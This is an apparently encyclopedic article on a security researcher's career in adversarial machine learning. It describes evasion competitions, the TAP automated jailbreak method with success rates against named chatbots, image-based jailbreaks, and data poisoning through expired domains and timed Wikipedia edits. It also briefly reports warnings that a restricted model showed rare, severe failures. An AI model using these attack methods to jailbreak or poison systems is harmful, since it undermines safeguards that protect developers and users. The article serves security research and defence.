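In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. MITRE lists eleven partners, including IBM, Nvidia and the University of Toronto. The matrix is a table of methods for attacking machine-learning systems, arranged by stage of attack. It copies the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks, so that security analysts would not have to learn a new scheme.

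Microsoft and MITRE began with methods they had found to work against production systems. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) added two observations from the company's own experience. Attackers who stole a model usually did so to evade the original, and they combined attacks on models with familiar methods such as phishing. The Azure exercise also combined attacks on models with familiar methods.

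Siva Kumar founded the matrix, according to USENIX. Anderson is listed second among the 21 Microsoft contributors to Microsoft and MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), after Siva Kumar. The names aren't in alphabetical order, so his position suggests a large contribution, though his specific role isn't listed. MITRE and its partners renamed the matrix ATLAS in 2021, according to Yee Wei Law of the University of South Australia. Microsoft's red team still uses ATLAS to classify its attacks.

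Microsoft released Counterfit, a program for attacking AI models to test their security, in May 2021. It started as a collection of scripts, each written to attack one model. With the finished tool, security testers can use a single set of commands to run published attack algorithms against many models, whether they process text, images or other data. The tool also records the results. Microsoft said its red team routinely used Counterfit on the company's own services and was trying it on models still in development.

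Pearce built Counterfit, initially for his own use, according to the podcast's hosts. The CyberWire's *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit* introduces him as the group's red team lead, and he worked under Anderson. So Anderson led the team that produced the tool, but there is no sign that he wrote it himself.

### The evasion competitions

Anderson and Zoltan Balazs, of the security company CUJO AI, designed the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition and held the first one in August 2019 at the hacker conference DEF CON, before Anderson joined Microsoft. Contestants had to alter malware so that machine-learning detectors would classify it as harmless, while keeping it working. They could study the three detectors' internals that year, and several contestants got every file past all three.

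Microsoft sponsored the 2020 competition, and Anderson wrote the company's announcement, *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020). Contestants could now submit detectors as well as attacks. Attackers saw only each detector's verdict, but the organisers gave everyone a copy of one detector, a set of decision trees trained on EMBER. A sandbox, an isolated computer that runs suspicious files and records what they do, checked that the malware still worked. Ties went to the attacker who had queried the detectors the fewest times. Winners received credit for Azure services, with $2,500 for first place, and had to publish their methods.

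About 60 people registered for the competition, but only two submitted a valid detector and only five attackers evaded any detector, the organisers reported in CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020). The organisers also had to correct the ranking because a software fault in the last five days had accepted every altered file as working, including files that crashed. Ryan Reeves, the apparent winner, lost first place to Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, who had also submitted one of the two detectors.

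The next year's competition had a second track, in which contestants disguised phishing pages (fake web pages that steal passwords). The competition, described in Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021), also offered a bonus prize for attacks that used Counterfit. More than 120 people registered. Four entrants got all ten phishing pages past all seven detectors, but CUJO AI had built those detectors for the contest, so the result is weak evidence of how commercial filters would perform.

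No contestant achieved a perfect score with malware. According to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021), the best detectors missed fewer than 0.2 per cent of almost 90,000 altered files. That rate includes every contestant's failed experiments, so it makes the detectors look safer than they were against a skilled attacker. The top contestants each got between 25 and 32 pieces of malware past all the detectors.

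The competition continued in 2022 with face recognition as a new target. By then Anderson had moved to Robust Intelligence, which joined Microsoft as one of the organisers.

### What real attackers do

Counterfit and the competitions taught people to attack models, but Anderson didn't think criminals were using the most advanced methods. In the 2021 podcast he said the risk was widespread, because almost every machine-learning system had weaknesses, but the threat, meaning people who exploited those weaknesses, was confined to areas such as fraud and content moderation. Those attackers often didn't know they were facing machine learning and guessed until something worked. He expected some of them to turn to algorithms once defenders had blocked the easy guesses, but wouldn't predict whether that would take one year or five.

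He also thought it premature to build detectors for attacks that nobody had yet seen, but he is an inventor on two Microsoft patents for "detecting an algorithmic attack against a hosted AI system" (one that users reach over a network). TREA, a patent directory, dates the grants to August 2024 and July 2025, after he had left Microsoft. The patents are not evidence that Microsoft ever used the method.

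Anderson developed the argument about guessing in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), written with five co-authors from universities, Meta and the security company Norton. The paper grew out of a July 2022 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, which opened with a survey of practitioners' views on defending machine learning. The survey's title quoted a typical response, "Why do so?" Anderson and his co-authors concluded that the practitioners' doubts had some merit.

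A gradient shows how a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. An attacker who can calculate it can find a very small change to the input that makes the model fail. Much academic research is about these attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers face a whole system, of which the model is one component, and choose the easiest way to attack it.

They give Facebook's defence against spam as an example of such a system. Before a model examines the content of a post, other layers check whether a program is doing the posting, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it behaves like a spammer's. An attacker has to pass every layer and usually can't tell which one stopped an attempt. Many published attacks need repeated automated queries, which are likely to trigger the first layer.

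Their main evidence on attackers' behaviour came from a commercial phishing detector. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted web domains. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. In 25 the phishers changed the style of the company's name, in 23 they blurred the logo, and in 20 they cropped the image. Some pages combined several tricks. None of the tricks required computing a gradient, and phishers had used similar ones against text-recognition software for decades.

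Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't prove how anyone had made a particular page. A bigger problem is that they examined only pages that left the detector uncertain. If a gradient attack had led the detector to classify a page as harmless with high confidence, that page would never have entered the sample. The study shows that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but not how rare sophisticated attacks are.

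The researchers also used the 2021 phishing contest to question how academics measure the cost of an attack. Researchers often count queries, and by that measure the winning team was the most efficient of the four with perfect scores:

| Final place | Queries | People and time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Two people, 42 days |
| Second | 343 | Not reported |
| Third | 608 | One person, 12 days |
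| Fourth | 9,982 | Not reported; probably automated |

The winners needed few queries because they applied expert knowledge of web pages over a period of weeks. They spent part of that time waiting to see how their rivals did, so the elapsed time overstates their effort. The fourth-place entrant's automated attack fooled every detector, and Apruzzese and colleagues thought it had probably needed little human work. This also weakens the case that sophisticated attacks take too much effort. A criminal who could make thousands of queries unnoticed might well prefer the automated attack.

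They then reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 89 per cent covered only deep learning, 63 per cent tested on images, and only 20 per cent included experiments on real systems. More than a quarter did not mention cost. The review is stronger evidence of a gap between research and commercial practice than the phishing pages are of what attackers do.

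### Deciding which attacks to defend against

The paper advises organisations to weigh the cost of an attack against the cost of preventing it. A defender first estimates what an attacker would gain and spend, to judge roughly how likely an attack is. That likelihood, combined with the damage the attack would do, gives the risk, and a defence is worth building if its cost is acceptable for that risk.

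Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sophisticated attack would cost a company 1 million dollars but has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year. The expected loss is 10,000 dollars a year. If blurred logos let through 50 phishing pages a year, each costing 4,000 dollars, the expected loss is 200,000 dollars, so the company should deal with the logos first.

Apruzzese and colleagues also asked researchers to specify what an attacker knows about every part of a system, and to drop the term "black-box", which papers defined in incompatible ways. Anderson had used the term himself in the malware-evasion study at Endgame. The group urged companies to give academics more access to realistic systems, and researchers to publish their code without fear of blame for honest mistakes. Researchers had released code for about half of the 88 papers.

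Many security researchers object to planning around the attackers seen so far, because more capable ones may appear later. They hold that a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret, and that tests should assume an attacker who knows everything about the system. Apruzzese and colleagues accepted this as a standard for research but not as a guide to a company's spending. Part of the disagreement is over how long an estimate based on today's attackers stays accurate. It goes out of date when a tool makes a difficult attack easy, and Counterfit was designed to make published attacks easier to run.

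*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) similarly recommends that most companies secure the infrastructure around a model before making the model resistant. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft's red team, adapts the title of Anderson's paper into one of its eight lessons. In one test, a model that accepted both images and text usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the red team wrote the instructions on an image. The team also found that handmade tricks for getting round a chatbot's rules circulated online far more widely than algorithm-generated strings of characters with the same purpose.

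This is useful support from a different kind of AI system, but it isn't fully independent, because the co-authors include Siva Kumar and Keegan Hines, who founded CAMLIS with Anderson. The red team also concentrated on simple methods, so it would mostly find that those methods work.

### The book with Siva Kumar

Anderson and Siva Kumar's book, *Not With a Bug, But With a Sticker*, came out in 2023. While they were writing it, under the title *AI's Achilles Heel*, USENIX described it as a survey of security vulnerabilities in AI systems and of why fixing them was "the next infosec imperative".

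That is more urgent than the paper, in which Anderson and his co-authors defended companies that gave such attacks a low priority. Both positions fit his distinction between risk and threat. The weaknesses were already widespread, so companies should prepare for attacks, but few criminals yet needed advanced methods to exploit them.

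## Robust Intelligence and Cisco: attack research, standards and products since 2022

Anderson next worked at Robust Intelligence, a start-up that the Harvard computer scientist Yaron Singer founded with Kojin Oshiba in 2019. His research there showed that some advanced attacks took little money or effort.

### From the start-up to Cisco

Robust Intelligence sold software that tested companies' AI models and data for weaknesses, and an "AI firewall" that screened a model's inputs and outputs. According to Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities*, whose author once worked there, the company's researchers also tested other firms' products. In 2023 they bypassed safeguards from the chipmaker Nvidia and made a language model release personal information from a supposedly secure database.

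Anderson seems to have joined Robust Intelligence as a distinguished engineer, a senior technical post, and then become chief technology officer. His Cisco and Splunk biographies list only the second post and give no date for the promotion. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, in August according to Harvard Magazine.

Anderson's current title is also slightly uncertain. Cisco lists him as Director, Security and AI Engineering, while Splunk, a software company Cisco owns, lists him as Senior Director of AI and Security. Both pages are undated, but the newest article on Cisco's page is from August 2025, and Splunk's page features an essay that was online by February 2026. Senior director is probably right, since a promotion between those dates would explain the difference. Neither biography has changed since June 2026, and there is no sign of a later move.

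### Buying part of a training set

Researchers had known for years that a small amount of bad training data can plant errors in a model, but most assumed that an attacker could insert such data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Anderson is the sixth of the nine authors, after Will Pearce, his former colleague on Microsoft's red team.

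Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the maintainers from distributing the pictures themselves, so each user downloads them from the original sites. Some site owners later stop paying for their domain names. Anyone who buys one of those names can then serve a different picture, with the old caption still attached, to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards.

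An attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular image collections, for 60 dollars a year. That share is about 41,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. To test the possible damage, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, about one in 400,000, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image 60 per cent of the time. In a second test, it made a safety filter treat a chosen image as obscene more than 90 per cent of the time. The domains for these experiments would have cost up to 1,000 dollars.

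The researchers also bought some of the expired domains and recorded more than 800 downloads of the collections that they could have poisoned, sending back an error message each time. They searched two of the collections for signs that somebody had already tried the attack and found none. The case fits Anderson's distinction between risk and threat, because the weakness was cheap to exploit but apparently nobody was exploiting it.

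Their second attack was on Wikipedia, which many developers use as training text. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and the program that makes the snapshots copies articles in a predictable order. A malicious edit made just before an article is copied would therefore stay in the snapshot permanently, even if editors soon undid it on the site. Carlini and colleagues used the previous snapshot to predict the copying times, usually to within about half an hour, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles. They did not test this by editing Wikipedia, and they ignored the account blocks and rate limits that would stop most people from making so many changes. The estimate is therefore better read as a sign that a targeted attack would work than as a forecast. Of 35 other language editions,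 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

For the image collections, the remedy is a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint of each picture as it was when the maintainers collected it. The download program discards any picture that no longer matches its fingerprint. Six collections, including LAION-400M, now publish these fingerprints, and the researchers added the check as an option to the most popular download program. But the check also rejects pictures with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched, because websites resize and re-encode their pictures. Three collections released after the paper first appeared had no fingerprints.

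The researchers suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back while trusted moderators corrected it. They estimated that a one-day wait would catch 90 per cent of bad edits, compared with 50 per cent after five minutes. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

### Automating jailbreaks

Anderson's other main study from this period concerned jailbreaks of chatbots already in use. A jailbreak is an input that makes a chatbot give an answer its safeguards should prevent. People had mostly written jailbreaks by hand. Some programs could generate them, but most needed access to the model's internals and produced nonsense strings that filters could easily detect.

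*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, an automated method for getting a language model to answer forbidden requests. Anderson wrote the paper with Singer and five others. TAP uses ordinary-looking text and requires no knowledge of the target model's internals. One language model rewords a forbidden request in several ways. A second model discards rewordings that have drifted off the subject, scores the target's replies to the rest, and keeps the most promising attempts for another round. TAP builds on PAIR, an earlier method that follows a single line of rewordings and discards none.

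They tried both methods on 50 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded and the average number of queries sent to the target per request.

| Target | TAP success | TAP queries | PAIR success | PAIR queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
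| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| PaLM 2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |

Trying several rewordings at once made the biggest difference. Without this, TAP's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84 to 48 per cent. Filtering the target's replies with Meta's Llama Guard gave little protection. TAP still succeeded 96 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, though it needed about three times as many queries, and 44 per cent of the time against Claude 3 Opus.

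GPT-4 both scored attempts during the attack and judged whether each attack had finally succeeded. This could have inflated TAP's measured success rate, because TAP was searching for answers that the same model would rate as successful. Mehrotra and colleagues also judged the answers themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, and got broadly similar results. Llama 2's near-total resistance is harder to interpret. Although small, it resisted the attack better than much more capable models, so resistance evidently did not depend on general ability.

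These scores come from nine targets that all date from 2024 or earlier, and there seem to be no published TAP results for the leading models of late 2026. More recently, Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reported critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that could let attackers steal passwords or run their own programs. An agent is a system that lets a model take actions, such as running commands, as well as write text. Current products are therefore still open to serious attack, but Underhill's report does not show how often a jailbreak would work on the models inside them.

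TAP also complicates the argument of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, because it works by guessing and computes no gradients. Against seven of the nine targets, it needed fewer than 30 queries per request on average. A criminal who had never read the research on gradients could have used it.

### The NIST taxonomy

In that same paper, Anderson's group had asked researchers to stop using the term "black-box", yet the title of the TAP paper uses it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead tried to build agreement on what such terms mean.

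Anderson helped write two editions of NIST's guide, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. NIST's citation for the earlier edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) misspells his name as "Andersen". He was one of six equal contributors to the current edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which defines a black-box attack as one by somebody who has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to send it queries.

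The guide separates predictive AI, such as a malware detector, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. It sorts attacks by when they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong results or extract private information. For generative AI, the guide adds a fourth aim, misuse, which means getting round the restrictions on harmful output. In Anderson's own work, altering malware to fool a detector is evasion, an attack on the integrity of a predictive system after its release. Swapping the pictures behind a list of web addresses is data poisoning, and a TAP jailbreak is misuse by direct prompting.

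The earlier edition dealt mainly with predictive AI. In Cisco's March 2025 post on the update, Anderson and his co-author Alie Fordyce wrote that the new edition had much more on generative AI, including indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a model will later read. The update also added an index with a code for each type of attack, so that other documents can refer to it precisely. Anderson argued that taxonomies help people in a fast-moving field communicate and organise what they know. The guide is voluntary, and NIST promises on its *Adversarial Machine Learning* page to update it yearly.

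Vassilev and colleagues write that nobody has proved the machine-learning algorithms in common use secure, as cryptographers have done for some of their methods under stated conditions. Some theoretical results also show limits to what the usual defences can achieve. Developers therefore adopt a defence because it seems to work, and a new attack may defeat it. Detecting attacks is also difficult, because recognising a deceptive input is as hard as classifying it correctly.

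Testing is another weak point. Researchers often measure defences under different assumptions, so their results aren't comparable, and few try hard to break their own defences. Many defences that look strong when published fail soon afterwards. Making a model resist attack may also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that some prompt injection attacks will succeed and to limit what an affected model can do, for example by giving separate models different permissions. The Cisco post sounds more optimistic. It recommends a "real-time prompt injection detection solution", a type of product that Cisco sells, and omits the guide's warning that no current measure gives full protection.

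### Malware in model files

Anderson returned to malware detection in his product work at Cisco. Developers often download finished models from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing them. A criminal can disguise malware as a free model because some common model file formats can hold program code as well as the model's numbers, and the code may run as soon as somebody opens the file.

Security departments often responded by blocking Hugging Face altogether. As an alternative, Anderson and Jesse Munos, a product manager, announced in a February 2025 post for Cisco that the company's existing security software for computers and email would now block known malicious model files from Hugging Face, even if they arrived in an attachment or through a shared drive. The work drew on research that Robust Intelligence had done since 2021 and on its AI Risk Database, a tool for investigating public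 models. Robust Intelligence launched the database in 2023 and later released it as open source with MITRE.

That August, Anderson and Fordyce announced that Cisco would scan every public file on Hugging Face with a new version of ClamAV, its free antivirus program. Hugging Face had nearly 1.9 million models and was adding about 12,000 a day. It had used ClamAV for several years, but the new version could also recognise dangerous code in common model formats. Cisco gave this feature to all ClamAV users. A related Cisco system, Cerberus, inspects models as they reach Hugging Face and passes the results to Cisco's paid products, which customers can also use to block models with risky licences or from particular countries.

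Neither post gives a detection rate or a false positive rate, the figures Anderson had used to compare detectors in EMBER. Anderson and Munos listed backdoors (hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger) in a model's numbers among the dangers of the AI supply chain, but the five threats they said the product covered all concerned harmful code, network connections and similar behaviour. This kind of scanning can miss a poisoned model because its file may contain none of these. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to inspect a model's numbers for tampering as they can inspect open-source software.

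Cisco has since released a free program that compares two models' designs and learned parameters to determine whether they share an origin, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). A company could use it to check a model's ancestry, though that wouldn't prove the model is safe.

### Specialised models against general ones

The team behind the Hugging Face scans, Foundation AI, also builds language models for security work. Cisco formed the team after buying Robust Intelligence and launched it in April 2025, according to GIXtools' *Cisco teams with Hugging Face for AI model anti-malware*. Its first two models, which appear in Cisco's *Securing an Exponentially Growing (AI) Supply Chain*, are small for language models, with 8 billion parameters each (the numbers a model learns in training). The first is adapted from Meta's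 Llama 3.1, and the second is for more complex reasoning. At the launch, Cisco planned to have analysts from its own security business and from Splunk create tests and data for training and evaluating such models.

How much Anderson contributed to the models is unclear. The August 2025 post lists Fordyce under Foundation AI but Anderson under Security and AI Engineering. He has promoted the models, though. In *Swiss Army LLMs Won’t Protect You. Purpose-Built Cybersecurity AI Will*, an essay for security executives on Splunk's website, he argues that defenders should prefer small, specialised models to large general ones, and his main example is Cisco's own model.

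Anderson first argues that software that automatically isolates computers or shuts down accounts has to be right nearly every time, because mistakes can be expensive. He puts the accuracy of general models at about 80 per cent, which would mean 2,000 wrong decisions a day for a company with 10,000 daily alerts. He doesn't specify which models or tasks the figure covers, or where it comes from. He also reports that "early results" favour Cisco's model over general ones, but gives no scores. The essay's figures from a Splunk survey show that computer downtime is expensive, but not which kind of model prevents it.

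The practical arguments for a small model are better. Security records are full of sensitive information, and some organisations can't legally send them to an outside AI company. A small model can run on the organisation's own machines, answers faster and costs less per alert. A model that does one job is also easier to test, and its failures are easier to plan for. Anderson had already seen a simple model that needed little computing power perform competitively, with EMBER's decision trees.

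Within months, Cisco was writing very differently about general models. It had tried two that their developers had released only to selected organisations, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and wrote in *AI-Powered Cyberattack Defense* (June 2026) that the experience had changed its view of future attackers. If such models became widely available, less skilled people could find and exploit software flaws, and ordinary criminals could run operations that had been too costly for them. Owners of old equipment that no longer receives repairs would be in the worst position.

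In November, Cisco announced that it would add Anthropic's Claude Mythos to AI Defense, its product for securing AI systems. The model would help plan and write attacks on a customer's own AI agents (Chang and Varakantam, 2026, *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*). Customers set the target and the objective but can't use the model directly. Cisco's software allows attacks only on systems that the customer has permission to test, links each exercise to a named person and keeps records for later inspection. Anderson isn't an author of the announcement.

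This is compatible with Anderson's essay as a choice of tool for a particular job. Sorting alerts is repetitive work on private data, and each mistake may disrupt the business. Red teaming rewards invention, because one good idea in ten may expose a serious weakness, and the failed ones do little harm as long as the exercise stays within its limits. Cisco's June guidance also supports his point about control. Cisco said that Mythos Preview usually behaved well but warned of rare, severe failures, and it advised organisations to run such models in tightly restricted environments.

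Cisco's later advertising conflicts with the essay's larger claims. Anderson wrote that general models "can't keep up" with the demands of cybersecurity and predicted that the industry would move to smaller ones. By November, Cisco was advertising a general model as the best available for one of the field's most demanding jobs. His accuracy figure also predates Cisco's experience with the restricted models, and it was the part of his case most likely to become outdated. The arguments about privacy and running a model on one's own machines don't depend on how capable general models become.

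Cisco has a commercial interest in both Foundation AI and AI Defense. The Foundation AI models are free, but they advertise the company's security business. AI Defense is a paid product with 400 to 500 customers, according to Narcisi (2026), in *Cisco Puts Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming*. DJ Sampath, the Cisco executive in charge of it, told Narcisi that he knew of no other red-teaming service with such a powerful model. His claim and Anderson's unsourced 80 per cent are both sales arguments. Customers couldn't yet test Sampath's claim at the time of the announcement, because the Mythos version was still "coming soon", and only for selected companies.
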